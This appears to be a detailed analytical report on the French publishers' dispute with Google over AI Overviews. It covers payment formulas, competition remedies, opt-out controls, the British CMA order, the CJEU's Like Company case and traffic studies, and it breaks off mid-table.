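"Taking account" of AI answers could mean quite different things for a newspaper. Suppose, using invented figures, that Google shares out €10 million a year in proportion to how often it displays each publisher's content, and that one newspaper accounts for 2% of displays in ordinary results. AI answers then come to make up a fifth of all displays of press content, and the newspaper accounts for 3% of those.

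| How Google counts AI answers | Total for all publishers | Payment to the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores them | €10 million | €200,000 |
| It counts them when dividing the same total | €10 million | €220,000 |
| It adds €2 million and divides that sum by displays in AI answers | €12 million | €260,000 |

In the middle row, the newspaper's extra €20,000 comes from other publishers, and Google pays no more than before. Only the last row resembles the dedicated payment that the alliance wants. Google's public description would fit either row, so judging the alliance's objection requires the terms of the offer. The payment does not depend on how many visits the newspaper has lost in either case.

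Google referred to the *display* of protected content, while Cœuré referred to protected content that AI Overviews *use*. Google might owe money only for a headline shown beside an AI answer under its own wording, but it could owe more under Cœuré's if the neighbouring right covers the underlying use.

With Bard, Google reserved its position on whether any of the press content was protected. It now accepts that AI Overviews and AI Mode can display protected content and that this should affect what it pays. The remaining dispute is about how much of an AI answer counts as protected content, what that content is worth and whether Google needed permission first.

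Missoffe told *Ouest-France* that AI summaries seldom appear for news searches and that Google still links to a range of media, Soumillon reported. Missoffe said the feared fall in visits "is not what happened elsewhere". Publishers dispute that. One regional press executive expected to lose 30% of the traffic from Google, according to Drecksler.

### Two ways for the Autorité to act

The Autorité could find that Google broke its commitments, the outcome the alliance emphasised in its statement. It could also issue interim measures like those against Meta. Landauro emphasised this option, reporting that the alliance wanted a similar decision.

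The alliance mentioned the Meta orders, but it explicitly demanded that Google respect its commitments, and that demand is the better guide to what it wants. The Autorité could still both enforce those commitments and order urgent measures if the alliance has alleged an abuse and requested such measures.

| | Breach of commitments | Interim measures |
|---|---|---|
| What the alliance must show | Google failed to do something it promised in 2022 | A likely abuse is causing serious and immediate harm |
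| Most useful evidence | Dated requests that Google did not answer properly | French traffic and subscription figures since 22 July |
| Google's likely defence | It gave notice and made an updated offer | Payments continue, and publishers can leave the AI features |
| Possible result | A fine, perhaps with daily penalties | Orders to negotiate and supply data |

#### Breach of commitments

The alliance's position would be strongest if it or a member had formally requested talks or data about AI Overviews before the launch and Google had missed a deadline, because the Autorité could then establish a breach from the correspondence. The unanswered questions that the CPA, GESTE and the SPIIL described may not be enough, because an ordinary letter does not start the commitments' deadlines.

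Without such a request, the alliance has to show that launching first was itself incompatible with good faith. It can draw on the Bard decision, in which the Autorité de la concurrence objected that the lack of a workable opt-out had undermined publishers' ability to negotiate payment, and publishers did not have to prove they had lost readers. The alliance can argue that launching before any agreement similarly weakens their position, because Google has less reason to offer good terms once it has the content. Google would answer that it now provides the opt-out Bard lacked.

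The alliance could also challenge Google's offer. To prove a lack of transparency, a publisher would need to show that it could not tell from Google's explanations how AI answers had affected its payment. The 2024 decision would support this argument, because the Autorité found Google in breach when publishers could not reproduce their offers. An updated licence with an unexplained increase for AI would have the same fault. Discrimination would be harder to prove. The alliance listed non-discrimination among Google's duties but gave no example of Google treating one publisher worse than another.

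PPC Land argued that the Autorité could decide whether talks began in time without first settling what the neighbouring right covers. That is right for questions of procedure, and the Autorité took the same approach to transparency in the Bard case. But to rule that Google's offer for AI answers was too low, it would need to know which parts of those answers publishers can charge for.

A breach finding might also come reasonably quickly. The Bard case took eight months from opening to decision, and the same pace would bring a ruling in April 2027, before the first term of the commitments ends. But Google settled that case, and if it contested this one, the Autorité would have to address arguments about AI that nobody made in 2024. Any fine would go to the French state, so publishers would benefit only if the fine led Google to improve its offer.

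#### Interim measures

To obtain interim measures, the alliance would first have to identify a likely abuse. It could point to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and to any refusal by Google to explain how it had calculated that offer. The Autorité objected to similar conduct by Meta even though Meta had made repeated offers, so Google's statement that it is still negotiating would not by itself rule out an abuse. The alliance would need to show what Google had refused to discuss or disclose.

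Harm would be harder to show than it was against Meta, because Google is still paying. But the alliance has a stronger argument than it had against Meta that the harm is irreversible. Even if Google later made up for an underpayment, newspapers would not get back the readers who have got used to reading answers on Google, or the subscriptions that some of them would have bought.

The alliance had little French evidence for this when it filed. Twenty days of midsummer figures could not show a lasting change, and Arcom's estimate came from other countries. Publishers had more evidence by the autumn, when the five groups that complained to the European Commission reported losses of both traffic and subscriptions since July, according to Position Zéro's *AI Overviews* (2026).

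Those losses would still have to be traced to AI answers. A site's search traffic can also fall because Google changes its ranking system or readers are less interested in the news. The most useful test would compare searches that produced an AI answer with similar searches that did not, but this requires data that Google holds. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Annexe 1 aux Engagements* (2026) requires Google to estimate the share of French searches that relate to news. Google does not have to report separately how many of those searches produce an AI Overview, so publishers can't readily check Missoffe's claim that few do.

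An order to hand over those figures might therefore be the most realistic interim measure. It would be less drastic than ordering Google to change the results page, and the figures would help both in negotiating payment and in assessing harm. The Autorité refused to set even a provisional price in the Meta case, so the alliance has little reason to expect one here.

### What has happened since August

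The Autorité does not appear to have announced an inquiry, a hearing or a decision on the complaint by early December 2026. This is not unusual. In the Meta case, the hearing took place about seven months after the alliance complained, and the same interval would put a hearing on this complaint in March 2027. On 29 October, the Paris court of appeal upheld the Meta orders, which made it somewhat safer for the Autorité to use interim measures.

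Google and the alliance have not announced a deal either, and the number of publishers that have accepted the updated licence is not public. Some may have done so quietly, since a publisher that asks for talks under the commitments must sign a confidentiality agreement. Publishers also don't have to wait for the Autorité. One that made a complete request the day after the launch was entitled to an offer by 23 October, and could then go to arbitration if it found the offer too low.

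The latest public step came on 29 October, when the five other groups, which are outside the alliance, filed their complaint with the European Commission (Position Zéro and Burnod, *Google AI Overview*, 2026).

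## The setting for leaving AI answers and the British order behind it

Google tells publishers that object to its AI features that they can opt out. A newspaper does this by choosing to exclude its links and content in Search Console. According to Google, every site is included by default. After a newspaper opts out, its articles normally disappear from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover within one or two days, although stored copies can take longer to clear.

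In 2019 Google showed no previews of French publishers' content unless they opted in, but it now uses their content in AI answers unless they opt out. The current default is hard to reconcile with a law that requires prior authorisation, if that law covers AI answers.

By default, a domain's setting also applies to its subdomains and directories, but Google's instructions let the owner register one of these separately and give it a different setting. A newspaper that keeps its investigations in one directory could therefore withdraw only those, though it can't yet withdraw a single article. PPC Land described the setting as all or nothing for a whole domain, which is true only of the default.

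Google may still use an excluded site's pages to improve Search in general, for example to understand the language of queries. It also warns that its answers may contain similar material from other sites. This seriously limits the setting's effect for news, because several newspapers usually cover the same event.

| Control | What it blocks | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt rule against Google's search crawler | Google's reading of the page, and so its use in AI answers and nearly all its presence in Search | At most a bare link |
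| "Nosnippet" tag | The extract under the link, and use of the page in AI Overviews | The link, and AI training |
| Google-Extended (launched for Bard in 2023) | Training of Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini app | Ordinary results, AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Exclusion setting (2026) | Links and grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover's AI features | Ordinary results, and AI training |

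Before 2026, Google recommended the nosnippet tag to publishers that wanted to stay out of AI Overviews. Internal slides disclosed in an American court case show that Google had planned to extend the tag to AI with "no public announcement", Press Gazette reported. Using the tag risked losing traffic, since French publishers that went without extracts in 2019 reported sharp falls. The new setting lets publishers leave AI answers without that risk.

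Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026) shows that the instructions for the setting were online by 25 June 2026, so French publishers also had more warning of it than PPC Land's date of 20 July suggests. But the setting itself began to appear on accounts outside Britain only in July, and not on all of them, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now*. Some French newspapers may have been unable to use it on launch day.

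### The British order of June 2026

Under a 2024 act, Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity. It can then impose proportionate rules on the company's conduct without first finding that the company broke the law. The CMA gave Google this status in general search on 10 October 2025. On 28 January 2026 it proposed rules on Google's use of publishers' content in AI.

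Google responded in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was exploring a way for sites to opt out of AI features specifically. *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google's Sulina Connal told publishers in February that this was a "huge engineering project". Less than four months later, on 3 June, the CMA imposed its rules and Google began testing the setting in Britain. The timing suggests that the CMA's pressure at least sped up the work.

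The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) covers choice, transparency and attribution. On choice, Google must let publishers withhold their content from grounding and training, inside and outside Search. It may not rank publishers lower for doing so, or get round their decision by paying another company to crawl their sites. It may still use open-source datasets that contain the articles, and it doesn't have to remove anything from models it has already trained.

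Google must explain how it uses publishers' content and report how often users see and click on it in AI features. It must also identify visits from those features, so that a newspaper can check whether these readers stay or subscribe.

Publishers wanted separate controls and figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the CMA did not require them. Google had argued that the two increasingly work as a "unified experience". That argument could be awkward for Google in France, where it might want to treat AI Mode as a new service outside the ordinary payment talks.

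Google must take reasonable steps to credit content clearly and accurately and give users a clear way to reach it. The CMA's draft guidance had referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant links, and the CMA dropped the phrase because it was ambiguous and hard to apply.

Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for ordinary search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler and still allow the search one. The CMA judged that separate crawlers would work about as well as better controls but cost more. It also said it would have to monitor Google's internal use of the content either way.

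Most of the duties took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to offer control over individual pages, because it told the CMA that this needed nine months of work. It is not yet clear whether Google met the December deadline.

The order does not require Google to pay publishers. Some publishers asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment, because they doubted they could afford to leave AI answers. The CMA expects the controls to put publishers in a stronger position to negotiate deals. It has said it will bring forward further measures "if needed".

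French newspapers benefit from the order only when Google uses their articles in answers shown to users in Britain. Google has said it will offer the setting worldwide and has proposed an opt-out to the European Commission, but the British order does not oblige it to provide page-level control or click figures for France. Unlike British publishers, French publishers have a binding promise from Google to make a payment offer and accept arbitration.

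### What a newspaper loses by leaving

The alliance complains that publishers lose visibility when they leave AI answers. How much they lose depends on how many readers use the links inside the answers, and on whether Google can write the answer without the newspaper that left.

In a field experiment with more than 1,000 users, Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%. Links inside the Overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks. The example below uses these two rates, rounded, and its other details are hypothetical. Newspapers A and B cover the same story and rank equally well. Without an AI answer, each would receive 1,000 visits from Google.

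| Situation | Visits to A | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| No AI Overview appears | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both newspapers stay | 650 | 650 |
| A leaves and B stays | 600 | 700 |
| Both leave, but Google uses other sites | 600 | 600 |
| Both leave, and Google can't write an answer | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When both stay, each gets 600 visits from ordinary links and 50 from the Overview. If only A leaves, Google writes the answer from B's article. A loses its 50 visits to B and does not regain the 350 readers it had already lost.

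The alliance is right that a newspaper loses something by leaving, but in this example the loss is fairly small. The Overview takes far more from A, whether A leaves or stays. This is a better argument for the alliance than lost visibility alone. Google can truthfully say that it doesn't penalise publishers for leaving, but it can't offer an individual newspaper the traffic it would have had without the AI answer.

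News sites could lose more than the example implies. Top Stories, a row of current news articles that Google offered long before AI Overviews, sometimes appears inside an AI Overview. Search Engine Journal reported that NewzDash, which sells tracking data to publishers, found this in 15.5% of the American and 17.46% of the British trending-news results with Top Stories that it tracked. NewzDash's founder expects that a publisher that leaves AI answers will also disappear from those rows. Google has not confirmed this, and NewzDash did not publish its sample sizes.

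Cohen and Davies (2026), in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*, cite a larger difference. In data from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, the click rate on ordinary links was almost three times as high for sites that an Overview cited as for sites it did not. Google probably cites pages that are more relevant to the query, which users would be more likely to click on anyway, so the difference doesn't mean that leaving would cut a newspaper's clicks by two thirds.

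### When leaving would pay

In the example, if A alone leaves, it gains when its departure prevents Google from showing an Overview in more than one in eight of these searches, because it gives up 50 visits for a chance of recovering 400. This counts only visits, and a newspaper that left would presumably also give up any payment for the use of its articles in AI answers.

Exclusive reporting is the obvious case where a newspaper might pass that threshold, but the advantage may not last. Cohen and Davies imagine a subscription newspaper that has left AI Overviews and exposes an official's wrongdoing after a long investigation. Its rivals publish their own versions without any new reporting, and Google's answer cites them, so they get the links and the credit for a story the newspaper paid for. The newspaper might have done better to stay in, at least once its rivals had published.

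Leaving AI answers suits material that others can't easily retell, such as specialist data or long analysis. It also suits publishers that depend more on subscribers than on advertising. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* suggests that subscription-heavy and niche titles may be the first to try it. Page-level control would help because a newspaper could withhold its exclusives while keeping its routine news in the answers.

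A collective exit could achieve more. If A and B are Google's only sources, B gains by leaving after A does, since its visits rise from 700 to 1,000. Publishers had no such incentive in 2019, when they faced a prisoner's dilemma. But if a broadcaster or a foreign news site can supply the same facts, every newspaper again does better by staying.

If the alliance's nearly 300 titles withdrew from Google's AI answers, the answers could lose a great deal of French local news, which has few other sources. The effect on national and international news would be much smaller. An agreement among competing newspapers to withdraw together could also raise competition-law problems.

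Publishers may also fear losing other income. Tobitt (2026) wrote in *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out* that Google had reportedly threatened to keep publishers out of its pilot AI deals if they left AI Overviews. Under the British order, Google may not "seek to prevent publishers from, or penalise them for, using the controls" (quoted in PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*). That clause was not yet in force in July, and its examples concern search results. Google could argue that it has no reason to pay for AI content from a publisher that has withdrawn it. In France, however, it promised after the Bard case that refusing AI use would not affect a publisher's payment talks.

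Another British rule could make leaving more attractive. On 17 June 2026 the CMA introduced a fair-ranking requirement that also covers AI Overviews (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes*). Owen Meredith of the *Daily Mail* takes it to mean that a publisher's article should appear above the Overview when the article is the most relevant result. That would matter a good deal, because Agarwal and Sen found that the loss of clicks came mainly from Overviews at the top of the page. But Meredith's reading is a publisher's interpretation, and the rule does not apply in France.

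### Google's case for the setting, and how many sites use it

Google presents the setting as the latest of many tools that give websites choice. It told the CMA that it has a reason to keep its answers accurate and credit its sources because publishers can leave. It opposed separate controls for training and grounding outside Search because a publisher could then accept the traffic while refusing to contribute to the model that makes the product possible.

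The setting gives publishers a separate way to opt out, which Bard at first lacked. It is less useful for bargaining, because publishers can't measure what they would gain or lose by using it. The reports announced in Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) show how often a site appears in AI features, but did not include clicks at launch. Phil Andraos, general manager of Reuters Digital, told Digiday that with enough data "we could make that decision very quickly".

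Google has not published the number of sites that have left AI answers. Paul Bannister, an executive at the media company Raptive, doubted that any publisher would leave. Stuart Forrest, formerly of Bauer Media, feared that Google would cite low use of the setting as proof that publishers are happy with AI search. Low use would be poor evidence of that, since Newspaper A in the example stays because 650 visits are better than 600, although it would much rather have 1,000.

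Google must report publishers' use of each control to the CMA, every six months in the first year. The CMA expects to have Google publish a summary or non-confidential version of these reports, which may omit the usage figures.

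## Whether the neighbouring right covers AI-written answers

When the alliance accuses Google of acting without prior authorisation, it assumes that Google needs permission to write answers from newspaper articles. Lawmakers designed the neighbouring right with search extracts in mind, but an AI answer can give readers the substance of a report in different words. The Autorité left open in the Bard case whether the right covers such answers, and the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has yet to rule on the question.

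Google may use an article in three ways, which the law treats differently. Its software copies the page to ground the answer. The answer may then closely follow the article's wording or only restate its facts.

### One news paragraph and two summaries

Suppose a regional daily publishes this invented paragraph:

Engineers closed the Pont des Saules at dawn on Tuesday after finding a crack as long as a man's arm in the second pier. The village's children had crossed the bridge to get to school for forty years. The mayor, Claire Vidal, said that repairs would cost €2.3 million and could not start before March.

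An AI answer could follow it closely:

Engineers closed the Pont des Saules at dawn on Tuesday after finding a crack as long as a man's arm in its second pier. The village's children had crossed the bridge to school for forty years. The mayor, Claire Vidal, said the €2.3 million repairs cannot start before March.

Or it could summarise it freely:

> The Pont des Saules is shut because one of its piers has cracked. The mayor expects the €2.3 million repair to begin in March at the earliest.

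Google's software has to process the whole paragraph to write either summary. EU law defines reproduction very broadly, as "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent" copying "in whole or in part" (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). Read literally, this definition covers the copy Google makes for grounding, whatever the user eventually sees.

The close summary also keeps the journalist's choices, such as the contrast between forty busy years and one empty Tuesday. The free summary includes only the closure, the crack, the cost and the date. Any rival newspaper may report those facts, and under the directive's preamble the right does not extend to "mere facts".

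A driver who wants to know whether a bridge is open can learn it from a summary that closely follows a newspaper's wording or from one that restates the facts freely, and the newspaper may lose the visit in both cases. The alliance complains mainly about answers that replace articles, but the neighbouring right protects against copying, which occurs only in the close summary.

### The arguments on each side

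Publishers have a good argument about grounding, because the right covers partial and temporary copies. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2025) made this point and added that as few as eleven words can count as a reproduction. The number comes from *Infopaq*, a 2009 CJEU case about a Danish company that scanned newspapers and stored strings of eleven words. The close summary repeats twelve words in a row, from "a crack" to "second pier". However, *Infopaq* was about authors' copyright, and a string that short could fall under the neighbouring right's exception for very short extracts.

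Publishers can also argue that Google makes the result available to the public. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a 2025 article on the Hungarian case below, argues that offering AI output through a public interface may engage a making-available right.

The alliance also relies on what Cœuré, the Autorité's president, said on 8 July: protected content "used" by AI Overviews must be paid for. Grounding an answer in an article uses the entire article, even when the answer displays none of it. But Cœuré's statement can't establish that a fact in a free summary is protected.

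Google's main reply is that the neighbouring right does not protect facts. In the Hungarian case, it said its chatbot had merely referred to some of the facts in an article, according to heise online's *Text generation*. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that the right does not cover summaries that paraphrase an article and quote no more than very short extracts. Google funded that study, though the reasoning follows fairly naturally from the directive's exceptions.

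Publishers can answer the argument about short extracts by citing French law, which withdraws the exception for them when an extract relieves readers of the need to consult the article. This answer works against a summary that stays close to the article's wording, but is much weaker against one that is freely reworded, because the condition only limits an exception for extracts. Google doesn't need that exception for a newly written sentence, which isn't an extract and was never covered by the right.

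Google also has defences for the copy made during grounding, as Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case* outlines. EU law permits certain temporary copies made as part of a technical process. It also has an exception for text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis of digital text and data "in order to generate information". Software that reads ten articles to answer a question arguably fits that definition.

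Publishers can answer the data-mining exception with two arguments. It applies only to works that Google can lawfully access, and publishers can opt out by reserving their rights. It also permits only reproduction, not making an article available to the public, so it can't excuse an answer that passes on the article's text. Google still has a plausible defence when it copies an open page and displays only facts, which is the most commercially important case.

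The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, urged the CJEU to be cautious. It stressed the difference between grounding and training, and warned that a loose description of a fast-moving technology could deprive society of some of the technology's benefits.

### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

*Like Company v Google*, the CJEU's first case on generative AI, began with an article on balatonkornyeke.hu, a free, advertising-funded news site about Lake Balaton. It is one of several Hungarian websites that Like Company runs. On 21 July 2023, the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake, which had been his dream for more than twenty years.

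An unknown user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise that article in Hungarian, as recounted by Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. Gemini described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. It added that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. (The figures don't even agree with one another, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.)

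These inventions matter because early accounts described the summary as close to the original. heise online reported the publisher's claim that it was more or less verbatim, and according to the Verfassungsblog commentary, Gemini had reproduced substantial portions of the article. The summary is a much weaker example of copying than the close summary of the bridge story.

Like Company's lawsuit concerns the use of its articles from 13 June 2023 to 31 May 2024. It relied only on the press publishers' right and told the CJEU that it claimed no copyright in the articles. On 3 April 2025 the Budapest regional court sent the CJEU four questions. In two of them, it asked whether a chatbot's answer can reproduce an article or make it available to the public, and whether it matters that the model only predicts the next word. In the other two, it asked whether training a model on articles is a reproduction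 and, if so, whether the data-mining exception permits it.

At the hearing in March 2026, a judge asked Google whether a model might memorise text. Google's lawyer conceded that it could not rule this out completely but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles, as Hong reported for Courthouse News. The lawyer said the model composes text from probabilities and does not retrieve stored passages. This answer applies better to training than to grounding, in which the software has just fetched the article and can work from its text. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* says Gemini almost certainly built its summary from the live page.

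### The Advocate General's test

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the CJEU, recommended that the judges not answer the training questions, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and training is not an "online use" of a press publication. For completeness, he added that the data-mining exception generally allows training. The exception does not cover training on obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026).

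Grounding fared differently. One heading of the opinion states that it "is an online use of a press publication", which brings it within the field of the right. Whether a particular use infringes the reproduction right then depends on two factors, according to the CJEU's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), the Spanish version of its press release:

1. whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, in particular by getting round an effective technical barrier such as a paywall;
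2. whether the answer only relates facts, or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

Rijo reads the factors as alternatives, either of which is enough. On that reading, the two bridge summaries come out as follows.

| How Google obtained the article | Close summary | Free summary |
|---|---|---|
| The page was open to its crawler | Probably infringes | Does not infringe |
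| Google got round a paywall or a block on crawlers | Infringes | Infringes, because of how Google obtained the article |

The second factor has two parts, whether an answer echoes the article's expression and whether it replaces the article. An answer that replaces the article without echoing its expression is not covered, and neither, it seems, is one that echoes a phrase but leaves the reader needing the rest. If the bridge paragraph opened a long investigation into why nobody had inspected the pier, even the close summary might not replace the investigation. A paraphrase may still be covered, because it can change many words and keep a recognisable way of telling the story.

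Szpunar justified this line by the purpose of the right, which is to protect publishers' investment without giving them a monopoly on the news. The line is a serious obstacle for the alliance because a newspaper may spend months uncovering a fact and still have no claim, under this right, against an AI answer that states it in different words.

For Google to infringe the right to control making available to the public, the article's expression would, as a rule, also have to be *systematically* recognisable in the chatbot's answers. A single screenshot of a close summary would therefore prove less than a set of answers to similar questions.

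The provider is responsible for infringing uses if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Szpunar thought Google seemed to have suitable measures, and that Like Company's example did not appear to meet the test. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) therefore describes only part of the result. Google lost the argument that the right could never apply to a chatbot's answers, but on Szpunar's view it may well win the case.

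### What the test would mean for AI Overviews

By the time of the hearing, Like Company's allegations also covered Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. The CJEU's account of the opinion deals with Gemini, but the reasoning should apply to AI Overviews because they also use grounding.

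The results may be less favourable to publishers, though. The Hungarian user asked for a summary of one named article. Someone who types "Pont des Saules closed" into Google wants to know about the bridge, and an Overview may combine the regional daily's report with the council's notice and a broadcaster's story. A combined answer is less likely to preserve any one newspaper's expression. The exceptions are stories with only one source, which are common in local news.

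If AI Overviews have a filter that works as Google said Bard's did, most Overviews will resemble the free summary. The alliance would need to compare actual Overviews with the French articles they drew on, and show that close matches are more than occasional failures of the filter.

The factor about access may not help the many subscription newspapers that let Google's search crawler read complete articles so that these can rank in Search, because Google doesn't bypass a barrier when it reads those pages. A publisher that uses the 2026 exclusion setting has a better argument if Google bases an answer on its pages anyway, but the CJEU would still have to accept that a setting on Google's own dashboard counts as a technical barrier.

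### Whether an open page implies consent

Google argued in the Hungarian case that publishers who leave articles freely accessible implicitly agree to chatbots using them. Szpunar rejected this. He noted that Google uses the same crawlers for search and for its chatbot, so a site that blocks them may suffer in search results. Failing to block them therefore doesn't amount to consent.

This supports the alliance's complaint about authorisation, at least for answers that the right covers. But unlike in the period covered by the Hungarian lawsuit, French newspapers can now opt out of AI answers and keep their ordinary links, so Google can argue that those that stay have made a real choice. The alliance can respond that failing to opt out is not the same as giving permission.

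Szpunar also thought his test would leave publishers "in a strong bargaining position", since chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news. The competition scholar Schrepel disputes this in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026). He counted 34 points in the opinion containing claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. Five competition authorities, including the Autorité, have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020, and Szpunar cited none of them.

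Schrepel's main objection is that bargaining strength depends on what each side can do if talks fail. The exclusion setting has made it safer for a publisher to refuse, but Google can still turn to another publisher, as in the earlier example of the two newspapers.

Unlike a copyright court, the Autorité can take this imbalance into account, but it can't order payment under the neighbouring right for material the right doesn't cover.

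The judges were still deliberating in early December 2026. They often follow the Advocate General's opinion, but they don't have to. Hong reported that the judgment would come several months after the opinion. The judgment will bind national courts facing the same question, so it could change the French dispute even though no French publisher is a party to this case.

### How far a state can make platforms pay

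A second CJEU case bears on what France can require of Google if an AI answer does use protected content. Italy gave its communications regulator, AGCOM, a role in setting fair payment for the online use of press publications. Meta challenged AGCOM's rules in an Italian court, which referred the matter to the CJEU.

On 12 May 2026 the CJEU held in *Meta v AGCOM* that a member state may provide for fair payment when publishers authorise platforms to use their publications, according to the court's *Member States may make provision for publishers of press publications to be* (2026). The payment must be "consideration for the authorisation", that is, the price of permission, in the passage quoted by The Next Web's *Meta loses Italian publisher pay case at EU's top court*. A state can't turn the publisher's right to refuse into a mere claim for money, according to *Italian transposition of press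 publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat.

The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Meta v. AGCOM* explains that the CJEU accepted a role for the regulator because a regulator can correct an imbalance of power while leaving the negotiations a matter of private law. This reasoning supports the Autorité's role in France.

The judgment also limits what the alliance can obtain. If Google writes only free summaries from open pages and the CJEU adopts Szpunar's test, Google would need no authorisation for them and so would have none to pay for. A French authority could not easily present a compulsory payment as the price of the neighbouring right. Google might still owe money for headlines or extracts displayed beside the answer, and it could agree to pay more than the law requires.

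If the right covers an AI-written answer, the judgment weakens Google's position. A revised payment formula would not by itself resolve the complaint about authorisation, because publishers must remain able to refuse it.

Szpunar applied the judgment to Belgium's law in his *Streamz* opinion of 19 November 2026. He considered that a platform that reuses an article already online performs a separate act covered by the publisher's right, according to the CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). The right does not apply when publishers put their articles on the platform themselves. That distinction may help Meta, which made a similar argument about publishers' own Facebook posts, but it helps Google less because its crawler fetches articles from the publishers' sites.

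He also accepted that a state can have an authority supervise the talks and require platforms to share data, if the data are necessary and publishers keep them confidential. Publishers must remain able to refuse a licence or grant one for free, and neither side can be forced to sign. Google's 2022 commitments are broadly compatible with this, because their arbitrators can set a price without forcing Google to take a licence.

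### The Munich ruling on Google's own words

On 28 May 2026 a Munich court ruled that AI Overviews are Google's own words. The ruling concerns who is responsible for the content of an Overview, for example when a false statement in it damages someone. The dolphin pool that Gemini invented shows why this is separate from the neighbouring right. Because the pool came from no newspaper, Google may be responsible for the claim, and no newspaper could say that Google had copied it.

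Treating the words as Google's own does not clear Google of copying. A plagiarist who puts their name to an essay is responsible for any libel in it and has still taken another writer's text. The close summary of the bridge story could likewise be both Google's statement and an infringement.

The ruling may still help publishers argue that Google is responsible for any copying. A court that treats an Overview as Google's own statement should be less willing to hold the user who typed the query responsible instead. It would still have to compare the Overview with the article to decide whether anything was copied.

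### The French bills

French legislation could help publishers enforce their rights but leave unsettled what those rights cover. Parliament does not appear to have passed the neighbouring-right bill since July 2026. The bill's role for the media regulator Arcom looks compatible with *Meta v AGCOM* as long as publishers can still refuse and platforms can still stop using the content.

In December 2025 senators introduced a separate bill on AI and protected works, which does not appear to have become law either. It would require courts to presume that an AI company had used a work if there were credible signs that it had, unless the company proved otherwise. This would help publishers most in disputes over training, where they rarely have evidence of use. With AI Overviews, a link to the article often already suggests that Google used it, and it is harder for publishers to show that the answer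 took more than facts.

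## How much traffic AI summaries take from news sites

The alliance's complaint contains one figure for lost traffic, a range of 33–38% that it credits to Arcom. The range concerns European markets where Google's AI features were already running, but Landauro applied it to the alliance members' own sites. English-language sources also differ on what the range measures. In CEPIC's translation of the alliance's statement, "between 33% and 38% of traffic loss is attributable to" AI summaries, which makes the range a share of the loss. PPC Land reported it as the size of the loss.

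The two readings of the 33–38% range give very different estimates. If the range is the share of a traffic loss caused by AI summaries, a site whose monthly visits from Google fell from 1,000,000 to 800,000 lost 66,000–76,000 visits to the summaries. If the range is the size of the loss itself, a site that started with 1,000,000 monthly visits from Google would lose 330,000–380,000 to the summaries.

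PPC Land gives the best account of what the alliance claimed, and Search Engine Journal's *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far* interprets the statement the same way. Louis Dreyfus, who runs the Le Monde group, a member of the alliance, added that the range applies to visits from Google Search, not a site's total audience.

What Arcom measured is much less clear, because the statement names no document, country, period or method. The range may come from a study of the economics of French news that PMP Strategy carried out for Arcom and the culture ministry. The same two numbers also appear together in two other places:

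- The analytics company Chartbeat found that Google search traffic to news sites fell by 33% worldwide and 38% in the United States over a year, according to Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge*.
- In the April 2026 draft of their field experiment, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, reported 38% fewer clicks and 33% more searches without a click when an Overview appeared.

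Neither pair of figures is an estimate for Europe. Chartbeat measured the whole decline, whatever caused it, and the experiment's figures apply only to searches with an Overview. Their match with Arcom's range may be a coincidence, and Arcom may have had its own European data. But without a stated method, the range is weak evidence of what publishers lose.

### The randomised experiment

Agarwal and Sen's experiment is the best evidence that AI Overviews themselves reduce clicks. In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks.

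The extension randomly assigned the 1,065 participants to three groups. The first group, of 396 people, saw Google as usual. For the second, of 374, the extension removed every Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 people to AI Mode whenever they searched. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure, so knowing what the researchers were testing is unlikely to have affected their clicks.

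The table gives the results for searches that triggered an Overview, from the June 2026 revision as PPC Land reported it.

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
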